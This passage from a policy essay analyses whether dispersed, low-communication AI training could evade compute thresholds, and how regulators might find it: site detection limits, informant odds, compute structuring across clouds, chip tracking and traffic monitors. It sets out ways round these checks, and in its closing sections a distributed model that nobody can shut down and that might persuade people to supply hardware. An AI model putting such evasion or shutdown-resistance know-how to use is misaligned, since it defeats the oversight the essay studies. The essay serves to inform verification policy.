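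These links would be fast enough to exchange gradients at every update, so the company would avoid the losses that come with DiLoCo. But Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single campus as long as they can get the power. More sites mean more equipment that can fail, more permits and more complicated software. A single campus can also run any future training method, including one that needs constant communication.

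Limited access to electricity is the main reason to split training across sites. Epoch AI reports that US requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid were taking over 55 months to process, and that utilities prefer several moderate customers to one very large one. But the smallest site in Epoch's example would still hold about 110,000 GPUs. Power shortages give firms a reason to build several very large sites, not thousands of tiny ones.

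For some states, chips are scarcer than money or electricity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of Colossus 2's. If Colossus 2 has reached its projected 1.1 million H100-equivalents, Horinger has nearly 80,000. That is well behind the frontier, but it would be enough to do 10^26 FLOP in under four weeks. A state in this position would need a dispersed network to pass today's thresholds only if it wanted to break an agreement not to do such runs.

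### How a ban changes the incentive

Today's thresholds give a firm little reason to disperse, because writing reports costs far less than wasting computing power. A ban on large runs, or a low cap on the size of clusters, takes away the cheaper option. Let *V* be the value of the finished model to its developer, *C* the cost of training it at one site, *k* the number of times more that a dispersed run costs, *p* the chance that the authorities stop it, and *F* the penalty. A secret run is then worth trying if

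$$(1-p)\,V - p\,F > k\,C$$

As long as large sites are legal, the developer can get the model for *C* without risk, so even a small loss of efficiency is a reason not to disperse. Under a ban, the alternative to dispersing is having no model. If dispersal triples the cost at the EU's threshold, as Rahman estimates, that alone would deter few rich developers. Their decision would depend mainly on the chance of being caught and the penalty.

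The penalty differs greatly between actors. A large company would risk its whole business, and its managers might face prosecution. A start-up that raises money by publicising its runs could hardly continue in secret. A powerful state has the least to fear, which is Mueller's objection to such agreements.

A low cap would also make the hardware harder to organise. A single Covenant-72B server, at about 18 H100-equivalents, would exceed the treaty draft's limit of 16. If each site held 16 H100-equivalents, the table's figures imply that a developer would need about 300 separate sites for a run at the EU's threshold, 3,000 for one at California's and 16,000 for one the size of Grok 4's. The developer would need even more sites to make up for the efficiency lost in merging so many replicas.

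## Whether dispersed hardware could be found

Anyone who trained a banned model would have to keep the hardware secret for months or years. Dividing it among small sites makes each site harder to recognise from outside, but it also means buying more chips, running more sites and having more people who know about them. Which effect matters more depends largely on the size of the training run.

### What a site looks like from outside

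For an overseer with no inside information, the best clues are a site's cooling equipment and its electricity use. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory worked out how these clues fade as sites get smaller:

| Size of site | Power draw | Typical cooling | What an overseer could confuse it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 known data centres, crypto mines, smelters, large hospitals |
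| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Up to 30,000 data centres, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-sized businesses in the United States alone |

A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres, but its cooling equipment would be unusual for a building that small. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. Joshua Clymer tested software that looks for such mismatches in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below that size.

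Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that overseers could find most undeclared sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them, but that smaller sites quickly become much harder to find. If a developer did try to hide them, they think overseers could not rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure depends on a single analysis of public data and that intelligence agencies may do better. The treaty drafters' informed guess for intelligence services was also about 10,000.

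A node at the treaty draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents draws about 16 kilowatts, roughly as much as a dozen households, which is too little to detect from the air.

### A year's work at the detection limit

If 10,000 H100-equivalents ran for a year at 40% of their nominal 10^15 operations a second, they would perform

$$10^{4} \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 3.15 \times 10^{7} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{26} \text{ FLOP}$$

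Such a site would cross the compute threshold for the treaty draft's ban in three days, the EU's threshold in a month and California's in nine and a half months. It would take four years to match the compute used to train Grok 4.

A developer with a site just below this size would not need DiLoCo. A single ordinary cluster could exceed all three thresholds without the losses that come from splitting a run, and still be hard to recognise from outside. Rules that depend on spotting buildings could therefore miss a developer that doesn't use low-communication training.

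Low-communication methods widen the gap. Four such sites could match Grok 4's computation in about a year, and experiments with four replicas have found only small losses. The methods would matter even more under a strict cluster threshold, because one informant or inspection could expose a site of several thousand chips as illegal, while owning a node of 16 chips would be legal.

### What grows as the nodes shrink

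Smaller nodes do not make the whole network smaller. In Rahman's model, a developer could reach the EU's threshold in about two years with 34 nodes, each under the treaty draft's limit. At Covenant-72B's speed, a 100-day run would need about 300 such sites. The two estimates rest on quite different assumptions, but both come to between 25,000 and 30,000 days of operation in total across all sites. A developer can run a few sites for a long time or many for a short time, and either option gives people opportunities to notice.

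A simple calculation shows how much this depends on the size of the run. Suppose that for every site, there is a 1% chance each year that someone reports it. The chance of at least one report is then

$$1 - 0.99^{\,\text{sites} \times \text{years}}$$

The table applies this to Rahman's cheapest networks, each running for two years, and repeats it with a chance of 0.1%.

| Run | Sites | Chance of a report at 1% per site per year | At 0.1% |
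|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (treaty draft's ban) | 2 | 4% | 0.4% |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU) | 34 | 50% | 7% |
| 10^26 FLOP (California) | 4,706 | Almost certain | Almost certain |

Both rates are invented, and real reports would not be independent, since one technician might look after several sites without knowing what the machines were for. But at any low rate, informants are a serious threat to a network of thousands of sites and a minor one to a network of two.

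MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) is more confident that dispersed hardware could be found. It argues that a secret network would need tens of thousands of nodes, each visited by technicians whose silence nobody could guarantee. That is several times the number of nodes in Rahman's model for a run of 10^26 FLOP, and hundreds of times the number for a run at the EU's threshold. The argument works for attempts to approach the frontier but not for runs just above the treaty's ban threshold.

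### Compute structuring

A developer that rents chips doesn't have to run any sites, but it leaves records with the cloud company. It could divide a run among several companies so that none of them sees enough to have to report it. If five companies split a run of 10^25 FLOP equally, for example, each would see only 2 × 10^24 FLOP. This is usually called compute structuring, after the financial offence of breaking a large payment into amounts too small for banks to report.

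Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for cloud companies to count each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. The counts would expose compute structuring only if somebody added them up across companies. The companies would also have to establish who really owns each customer, as banks do, because a developer could otherwise appear as several unrelated firms.

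Cloud companies can also examine how the chips behave. Ansari reports that software using power, network and chip-activity data has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy. The accuracy falls when a run is spread over several companies, and nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who are trying to fool it. Even if the software were right 95% of the time about guilty and innocent customers alike, and one customer in a thousand were training in secret, about 50 of every 51 alarms would concern innocent customers. An alarm could help investigators decide whom to question, but it would be weak evidence of secret training.

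US rules on rented chips have so far dealt mainly with China. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through overseas data centres, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Neither that rule nor better sharing of cloud records would reveal chips that a developer owns.

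### Following the chips

Overseers who track chips from the factory do not need to identify the buildings where they are used. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect overseers to be able to track new chips even under very low thresholds. If overseers can do this, they need to search for hidden chips only once, when an agreement begins.

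That first search would be difficult. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million H100-equivalents and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but it located the sites of only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. Most of those probably belong to universities and smaller companies with nothing to hide. But a run at the EU's threshold would need only about 5,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days at Covenant-72B's efficiency, or half a percent of that million, and a run the size of Grok 4's would need a quarter of it. A registry that missed 5% of the world's chips could therefore still make a secret frontier run very hard, but it would do little to stop a run at the EU's threshold.

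A registry records where the owner says a chip is. To check this, Rahman recommends a method in which a server at a known place sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that takes *t* seconds puts the chip within

$$d \le \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

of the server, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow this down, but ordinary network delays of a few milliseconds already correspond to hundreds of kilometres. The method is well suited to showing that a chip has left a country. It is much less suited to showing whether chips in the same region are in one declared data centre or in fifty undeclared rooms. Rahman expects it to lead authorities to the nodes of a secret network, which would take much better precision or a further search on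 the ground. He is on firmer ground when he says that a large number of chips going silent would itself raise the alarm.

He also notes that older chips often lack the firmware these checks need, and that owners can't add it later. Those chips will remain outside the system for as long as they are useful.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed in early December 2026 to include the measure in the annual defence bill. Both chambers still had to pass the final bill.

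The bill's effect would depend on which mechanism the department chose. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allowed inspections of facilities, written assurances from companies, or signals from the chips. Written assurances would add little, because the present system already relies on trusting what owners report.

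The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply. They never put this in writing. Nvidia has since announced, as Eastland also reports, that cloud companies outside the US must install software that can report the location of its processors for US government audits. This makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least when customers cooperate.

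The bill aims to stop smuggling to China. Its tracking rule covers exported chips, so it would not help anyone find an undeclared network inside the United States. Even for exports, knowing the owner does not always lead to quick action. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and a major Nvidia customer, faced allegations that it had helped provide restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce agents investigated for months before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, and that Megaspeed was not placed on the trade blacklist until November 2026. That gap of roughly a year is about half the time Rahman gives a secret developer to finish a run.

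### Informants, money and inspections

Rewards for informants need no new hardware, so a government could offer them immediately. The *Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a US bill, would pay people 10% to 30% of the fines collected when their information exposes illegal chip exports. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the bill would also forbid employers to retaliate and require the government to investigate credible reports within 60 days. The Senate passed it in May 2026, but the House does not seem to have voted on it.

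A second bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect employees and contractors of AI companies who report dangers or violations of federal law. Its sponsor tried to fast-track it in September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

Neither bill offers a reward for reporting a secret training run in itself, and Rahman proposes a separate programme for that. Rewards taken from fines also have a weakness against foreign states, because an informant who has taken a large risk gets nothing if the US government cannot collect the fine.

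Financial investigators could look for the purchases. Rahman says they would easily notice hundreds of millions of dollars spent on AI hardware in a market economy, and could treat a series of smaller orders like suspicious bank transactions. This works poorly for the smallest prohibited run, which he estimates needs less than $2 million of hardware.

Once investigators suspect a site, inspectors can visit at short notice. The United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities this way 18 times a year between 2011 and 2022. At that pace, visiting 10,000 data centres would take more than 500 years, so inspections can only follow up other evidence. One confirmed node could lead inspectors to the rest of the network, but proving what the node is for may be hard. Owning 16 H100s would be legal, and Rahman doubts that a regulator could always show that a node had taken part in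 a larger run. He also recommends visiting suspected sites at the same time, because a run using a method like Decoupled DiLoCo can continue after losing some of its nodes.

Rahman rated the main measures as follows. "Burden" means the cost to people who aren't training anything in secret.

| Measure | Against companies and other non-state groups | Against states | Burden | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
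| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Traffic monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Rewards and protection for informants | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

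These are one researcher's judgements, and nobody has tried the measures against a real hidden network. The ratings also don't reflect the size of the run, although a programme that works well against 4,706 sites may fail against two. The gap between the two columns of ratings is easier to accept, because a company's employees can go to the police and a court can demand its suppliers' accounts, while a state controls both the police and the courts.

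*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 framework for this problem, combines checks on chips, checks on the surrounding equipment and information from staff. As in Rahman's proposals, independent methods should cover one another's failures. That helps most when the methods are in fact independent, but a state that keeps inspectors out can usually silence informants as well.

### Counting memory as well as speed

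The treaty draft originally measured clusters only by computing speed. But the size of the model a node can train depends on its memory, and some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed. A node of such chips could stay under the limit of 16 H100-equivalents while having more than three times the memory of 16 H100s. It could then hold a larger model, so the developer would waste less computation on overtraining.

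MIRI has therefore changed the definition of a covered cluster to include any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in computing speed or has more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The draft already prohibited undeclared networks of small nodes, whatever their memory. The change limits what each node can contribute if nobody discovers the network.

In Rahman's analysis, the largest model an unregistered node can hold shrinks from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, the developer would need about five times as many nodes to get an equally good model and would pay roughly 50% more. The number of nodes rises faster than the cost because each node contains fewer chips. MIRI's earlier announcement said the change "nearly doubles" the cost, without specifying a particular run.

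The extra sites probably matter more than the extra money. With 170 sites instead of 34, five times as many, the chance of at least one report over two years would rise from 50% to 97%, at the invented rate of one report per hundred sites a year.

However, the amendment does not cover some of the networks that worry Rahman. His cheapest options for 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP both use nodes of 16 H100s, which have exactly 1,280 gigabytes of memory and so do not exceed the new limit. The amendment makes training runs in the middle of his range harder but does not affect those at either end.

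Rahman expects little trouble for legitimate users, because workstations and standard servers with eight H100s have at most half the 1,280 gigabytes of memory he would allow without registration. That margin will shrink as chips improve, and Covenant-72B's eight-chip servers already exceed his limit on computing speed. He also writes that only clusters with 4,000 gigabytes or more would have to register, which contradicts the 1,280 threshold.

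### Network limits in declared data centres

An agreement might let declared data centres run existing models but not train new ones. Chips exchange far more data when training a model than when answering users' questions, so an overseer could tell the two activities apart by measuring traffic without reading it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested this on two nodes with two Nvidia A100s each. They installed software that recorded the traffic between the nodes and treated any sustained rate above 1 megabyte a second as suspicious.

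| Activity | Traffic between the two nodes |
|---|---|
| Conventional training | 2 to 3 gigabytes a second, continuously |
| DiLoCo, with an exchange every 500 steps | Almost nothing, then bursts of 0.15 to 0.2 gigabytes a second |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 kilobytes a second |
| Answering text prompts | About 10 kilobytes a second |

DiLoCo cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the software still detected it because each exchange produced a burst more than a hundred times the alarm level.

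The result is encouraging, but the test used only four GPUs. Sarbakysh and Moskvin used plain DiLoCo, without the compression that made Covenant-72B's messages 146 times smaller, so traffic from newer methods would be much closer to the alarm level. They warn that further advances could bring training below it. Reinforcement learning could also be hard to detect, since it consists mostly of generating answers, which looks like ordinary use. Ordinary use could also set off false alarms. Sarbakysh and Moskvin roughly estimate that a 72-GPU machine serving a DeepSeek model produces 1.4 megabytes of traffic a second, which is already above the alarm level, and loading a model exceeds it too.

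The software also runs on the operator's machines, so the operator could falsify its reports. A government that distrusted the operator would need tamper-resistant hardware or an enforced cap on the connection. Sarbakysh and Moskvin calculate that a reasonable cap would slow training about a hundredfold.

None of this works at an undeclared site, because the operator has to install the monitor. An overseer there could see only what the internet provider sees of the traffic, and Rahman rates the effectiveness of that as very low against everyone. Most internet traffic is encrypted, and a node in his model needs no more internet capacity than an ordinary American household. Network limits could still stop the owners of declared chips from quietly lending them to a hidden network, which would force a secret developer to find all the hardware elsewhere.

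### What the search would cost other people

Rahman rejects the two measures that would intrude most on ordinary people, which are also the least useful. Monitoring everybody's internet traffic would expose a great deal about their lives while revealing very little about training. Capping home internet speeds far below today's levels would harm millions of households to slow down a few developers.

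The measures he recommends mainly affect people who own or rent AI chips, but they have drawbacks. Sharing cloud records would show competitors or officials which companies are preparing large projects. It would be better to send a regulator only the customer's identity and total chip-hours, and have the regulator ask for more when the total approaches a threshold. Customers abroad could object to location checks because they would have to let the US government see where their hardware is. Scher and colleagues accept that inspections under their treaty could leak sensitive information and that the treaty would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, but they consider the present course more dangerous.

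Whether dispersed hardware could be found depends heavily on which chips the rules cover. Koopmanschap and Barten left gaming cards out of their analysis, and a registry of data-centre chips would not affect people who own gaming cards. Pluralis-8B's network, which consisted mostly of such cards, had the computing power of only about 40 H100s. Registering every gaming card to prevent runs of that size would be grossly disproportionate. If such networks grew several hundredfold, exempting home computers would be harder to justify, and the search for hardware would start to resemble the control of all computing that Mueller warns about.

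## Whether a model behind the frontier matters

How hard authorities should look for dispersed hardware depends on what people could train with it. Dispersed networks are unlikely to produce frontier models soon, but a model behind the frontier can still be dangerous. A government worried about a particular ability, such as helping a novice design a pathogen, needs to know when a small network could train a model that has it, regardless of how far ahead the leading companies will be by then.

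### A moving standard and a fixed one

Training gets cheaper because chips do more operations per dollar and because better methods need fewer operations. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of this. The "access effect" is that more people can afford a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The "performance effect" is that everyone, including the leaders, gets a better model for the same money.

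Suppose a dispersed project's runs grow by a factor *g* each year, and better methods make each operation worth *a* times as much. If the leaders have the same methods, *a* helps both sides equally and the gap between them depends only on how fast their runs grow. But if the project wants to match a fixed level, one that would take *K* operations with today's methods, and can perform *C* operations today, the wait is

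$$t = \frac{\ln(K/C)}{\ln g + \ln a}$$

If both sides' training runs grow fivefold a year and methods improve threefold a year, a project that starts a thousandfold behind will stay a thousandfold behind, but it will reach each level the leaders reach about two and a half years after them.

Pilz and colleagues expect that the largest developers will usually discover dangerous abilities first, and that the delay before those abilities spread will give everyone else time to prepare. Leading companies could use their stronger models to find and repair software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. The delay may help less in biology, because even a much better model might not find a cure for an agent that a weaker one helped to design.

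Some dangerous models may also need very little computation. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about 10^20 FLOP to train. One H100 could do that in little more than a day at its nominal speed, so nobody would need a dispersed network to train a specialised biological model of that size.

### How long a fixed level would take

Covenant-72B shows what a dispersed network can already do, at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI puts GPT-4, released in March 2023, at around 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 40 times as much. If the network never grew, better methods alone would have to make up the difference. At a threefold improvement each year, that takes

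$$\frac{\ln 42}{\ln 3} \approx 3.4 \text{ years}$$

from GPT-4's release, and at sixfold it takes 2.1 years. The table repeats the calculation for four published estimates, and for the roughly thousandfold gap to Grok 4. The ranges in brackets follow from each estimate's own range of uncertainty.

| Estimate | Yearly improvement | Time to GPT-4's level | Time to Grok 4's level |
|---|---|---|---|
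| Study of pre-training, 2024 | 3 times (1.5 to 64) | 3.4 years (0.9 to 9) | 6.3 years (1.7 to 17) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times (2 to 50) | 2.1 years (1 to 5) | 3.9 years (1.8 to 10) |
| Epoch AI newsletter, author's guess | 10 times (2 to 50) | 1.6 years (1 to 5) | 3 years (1.8 to 10) |
| MIRI, author's guess | 20 times (2 to 200) | 1.2 years (0.7 to 5) | 2.3 years (1.3 to 10) |

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). It takes the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, which predicts a model's error from its parameters *N* and training tokens *D*, and assumes that both count for more every year:

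$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{p(Y-Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{q(Y-Y_0)}$$

*Y* is the current year and *Y*₀ a reference year. Because computation is proportional to *N* times *D*, a threefold yearly improvement means *p* and *q* add up to about 1.1.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured ability directly. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale by assuming that a model's score depends on the difference between its capability *C* and the benchmark's difficulty *D*:

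$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(C - D)\big)$$

The function σ keeps the score between 0 and 100%, and α reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. GPT-4's capability is 1.60 on this scale, and GPT-5's is 2.65. By Ho and colleagues' conversion, GPT-4 could complete about half the tasks that take a person four minutes, and GPT-5 about half of those that take three hours. Regulators are therefore likely to worry more about later models than about GPT-4, although GPT-4's level is convenient for testing the calculation.

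The highest estimate, from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), is of something slightly different, namely how quickly other developers can reproduce an ability once somebody has shown it. For each level of ability, the paper draws a line through the models that reached that level with the least computation so far. The computation needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and almost 60-fold on a weighted average, but individual lines range from about twofold to 30,000-fold. A critic commenting on the paper objected that models such as Grok 3 had used a great deal of computation to make up for inefficient methods, which makes later models look too good. Leaving out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B lowered the average to 44-fold and left the median unchanged.

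Catching up can be so fast partly because of distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's newsletter opinion piece *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's ability with 3% of the computation. The 3% excludes the computation used to train the larger model. Distillation can therefore help a dispersed project follow the frontier, but only after someone else has trained a frontier model and made it available.

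### Why Covenant-72B is not as good as GPT-4

Covenant-72B appeared three years after GPT-4 and is about as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in July 2023 after training it with 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. By the three faster estimates in the table, Covenant-72B should already have passed GPT-4, and by the slowest it should have been only a little short. To match Llama 2 70B, Covenant AI still used more than half as much computation as Meta had 32 months earlier. If the computation needed had fallen threefold a year, it would have dropped 19-fold over that period, and at sixfold a year it would have dropped about 120-fold.

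Merging many replicas explains some of this inefficiency. In a test on a much smaller model, AdamW with 16 replicas wasted about half the computation. Even after allowing for the same loss, Covenant-72B would be about five times less efficient than the slowest estimate predicts.

The training data probably explains more. Lidin and colleagues used ordinary web text from a public dataset for 99% of the tokens, and a richer mixture with instructions, code, mathematics and synthetic text for the last 14 billion. Epoch AI argues that better data may account for most recent progress, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it. A start-up can't download the data those companies pay for, as it can public web text.

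Better fine-tuning data helped Covenant-72B on some tests. Its chat version scored 26.3% on MATH, a set of competition math problems, compared with 10.7% for Llama 2 70B's chat version. But it scored lower than Llama on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, at 55.0% compared with 63.2%. The developers' fine-tuning data left out examples with long chains of reasoning, which newer models rely on heavily.

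Outsiders also have trouble learning the leaders' methods. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues write that new methods now spread mainly through leaks, independent rediscovery and staff who change jobs. The 2024 study's model nevertheless assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given time, as one of its researchers concedes in the Epoch AI newsletter. According to a critique he cites, correcting this assumption could make the estimated rate of progress up to nine times slower.

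Another reason for doubt is that some improvements work much better in large runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed innovations from small models and measured how much more computation the models then needed. These innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and others they surveyed accounted for less than another tenfold. Most of the rest appears to come from two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the run. Developers replaced the LSTM, an older design, with the transformer, and began balancing parameters and training text as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about sixfold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

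Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress has favoured developers with more computing power. However, their own experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and they had to extrapolate a hundred-thousandfold to reach the size of real models. Covenant-72B is already a transformer with roughly the recommended balance of data to model size, at 15 tokens per parameter, so a network of the same size cannot gain again from adopting the transformer or correcting that balance.

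The waiting times in the table are therefore best read as what a project could achieve with the best methods and data. Small models from large companies, including the 8-billion-parameter models that Ball compared with GPT-4, have come much closer to that. A dispersed project that obtained similar data could improve quickly without adding chips.

### Starting from somebody else's model

A project can avoid most of the cost by downloading an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, and improving it with reinforcement learning. Kryś and colleagues consider this kind of post-training particularly suitable for dispersed networks, because most of the machines only have to generate attempts at problems. INTELLECT-2 discarded every group of attempts that had all earned the same score, because such groups don't help improve the model. The dispersed machines had to generate more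 attempts to replace them, which increased their share of the work. Prime Intellect has used a similar network, SYNTHETIC-2, to generate training data.

There is good evidence that post-training can replace a lot of pre-training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models did as well on science and mathematics tests as ordinary models trained with about ten times the computation. An earlier study it lists estimated that individual post-training techniques gave gains equivalent to using five to 30 times the training computation. If a network achieved a tenfold gain by post-training DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the result would match a model trained with about 3 × 10^25 FLOP on such tests. That is over 60 times Covenant-72B's total, and the network would have done only the post-training.

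No dispersed project has shown a gain of that kind. INTELLECT-2 improved on its starting model by about two points at most in the developers' own tests, and Kryś and colleagues cite independent results in which it seemed to do worse than that model. They could not tell whether the cause was dispersal or a wider problem with research on reinforcement learning. INTELLECT-3 improved much more, but it was trained on a single cluster. Nobody has yet used a dispersed network to give strong reasoning to a large model that had only been pre-trained, or to teach a large model long practical tasks such as repairing software projects.

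Fine-tuning is a problem for any rule that counts only a project's own computation, because much of the model's ability comes from a training run that somebody else has already done. The treaty draft therefore caps further training of existing models at 10^23 FLOP. The network that trained Covenant-72B used almost five times that much computation, so the cap would restrict a network that already exists.

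This route depends on large developers continuing to publish their weights. Long, at Pluralis, thinks companies will stop giving away models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. If they do, dispersed pre-training would matter more as a source of open models, as Kryś and colleagues point out. Nobody could withdraw the models already released, however.

### If frontier training stopped

An international halt would hold the supervised developers at a fixed level, and any project outside the agreement could gain on them. Pilz and colleagues describe something similar for tasks with a natural ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so the leaders have little left to gain and everyone else can catch up. Unlike a natural ceiling, a legal cap would hold back only those who obey it.

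How soon a dispersed project caught up would depend on how fast it could still grow and improve. For a gap of a thousandfold, the formula gives:

| Yearly growth of dispersed runs | Yearly improvement in methods | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 3 times | 2.6 years |
| 5 times | 1.2 times | 3.9 years |
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 6.3 years |
| 1.5 times | 1.2 times | 12 years |

The first row assumes that a halt would change nothing for the outsiders, which is unlikely. They would have only existing frontier models to learn from, and distillation cannot take them past those. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that much past progress came from making runs larger, stopping large runs would slow progress. Researchers also need large runs to find out which ideas work. Epoch AI quotes an OpenAI researcher saying that many innovations look good at small scale and fail at large scale.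 A chip registry would make it harder to gather hardware, and chipmakers might develop new products more slowly if their largest customers had less use for them.

Other effects of a halt would help outsiders. Leading companies know methods that small projects do not, and these could spread for years as staff left. Chips that companies had reserved for frontier training might also become available, unless the agreement controlled where they went.

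A halt with a low cap would also change which models count as behind the frontier. The treaty draft would ban training any new model with more than 10^24 FLOP, so a secret run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would be larger than any lawful new run, though modest by today's standards. Models from before the agreement would still exist, so the secret run would not immediately produce anything new, but it might later as methods improved.

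### A model with no single off switch

Kryś and colleagues also worry about who could stop a dispersed model. Some proposals for managing catastrophic risk depend on being able to shut down a model, during or after training, if it behaves dangerously. Officials could tell a company to switch off its servers, but they would have nobody to instruct if the network belonged to thousands of people and had no central organiser.

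Long named this the "No-Off Problem" and calls it the most significant long-term risk of the networks he wants to build. If each member holds part of a model, the model keeps running as long as enough members stay online to cover all the parts. The chance to earn money from it gives members a reason to stay and others a reason to join. A persuasive model could also convince more people to contribute hardware.

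Long suggests that, in an emergency, outsiders could join the training network in large numbers and contribute harmful updates until the run failed, accepting the cost. But developers are working hard to prevent this, with checks like those in Covenant-72B's network. He acknowledges that if these checks became near-perfect, only measures such as physically disrupting communications would remain.

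His main reply is that decentralized projects reduce other risks by more. He argues that if contributors pooled their hardware and shared ownership, companies would have less reason to race one another and neglect safety. Everyone would know what data and methods were used to train a model, so hidden flaws would be harder to plant. The weights would stay divided among the members, so nobody could take a private copy and strip out its safeguards without the others' agreement. These arguments are about the overall balance of risk, and none of them offers a way to shut a model down.

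For now the problem is mostly hypothetical. Existing networks have depended on central services, such as the one that controlled who could join Pluralis-8B's training. Running a large model on scattered machines is also slow. Long cites a volunteer system, Petals, that produced up to six tokens a second from a 70-billion-parameter model, which might be enough for a single user willing to wait. Kryś and colleagues add that running a powerful model on a large scale still requires specialised chips, and that most of these are in large data centres, where authorities can intervene.

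Publishing a model's weights raises much the same difficulty wherever the model was trained. Anyone can download Covenant-72B and run it on a suitable server, so shutting down the network that trained it would not stop people from using the model. Dividing the weights among the network's members, as Long proposes, would prevent copying, but it would also make the network harder to shut down.

### The case for open projects

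Supporters of decentralized training see it as more than a way around large companies. Long imagines a few private models tutoring most of the world's students and shaping how they think about contested questions. Under his plan, smaller countries could contribute computing power to a shared model and have a say in its design, instead of buying whatever American or Chinese companies offer. Kryś and colleagues also think cheap, collectively owned models could defend against the concentration of economic and political power.

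They think decentralized projects may have a technical advantage with private data. People and organisations hold huge amounts of data, including conversations and car sensor records, that they do not want to give to an AI company. A suitable network could train a model on the data where it is stored and send out only updates to the model. This could produce models that suit local needs better and let countries cooperate without sending their citizens' data abroad.

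Openness also helps outsiders study a model. Lidin and colleagues published checkpoints from during the training as well as the final weights, so researchers can follow how particular abilities developed. That benefit comes from publishing and does not require dispersed hardware. K2's developers also released their model openly after training it in a conventional data centre. Long's plan would give up part of that benefit, because outside researchers cannot fully examine a model whose weights nobody can extract.

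Kryś and colleagues recommend that policymakers consider marginal risk, meaning the danger a dispersed model adds to what people can already do with other models. They think governments may not need to intervene at all if dispersed models stay well behind the frontier and defences improve in the meantime. Covenant-72B would add very little marginal risk, since stronger open models were available before its release. But a dispersed project that matched a dangerous closed model would add significant risk, even if the leading companies had moved far ahead by then.
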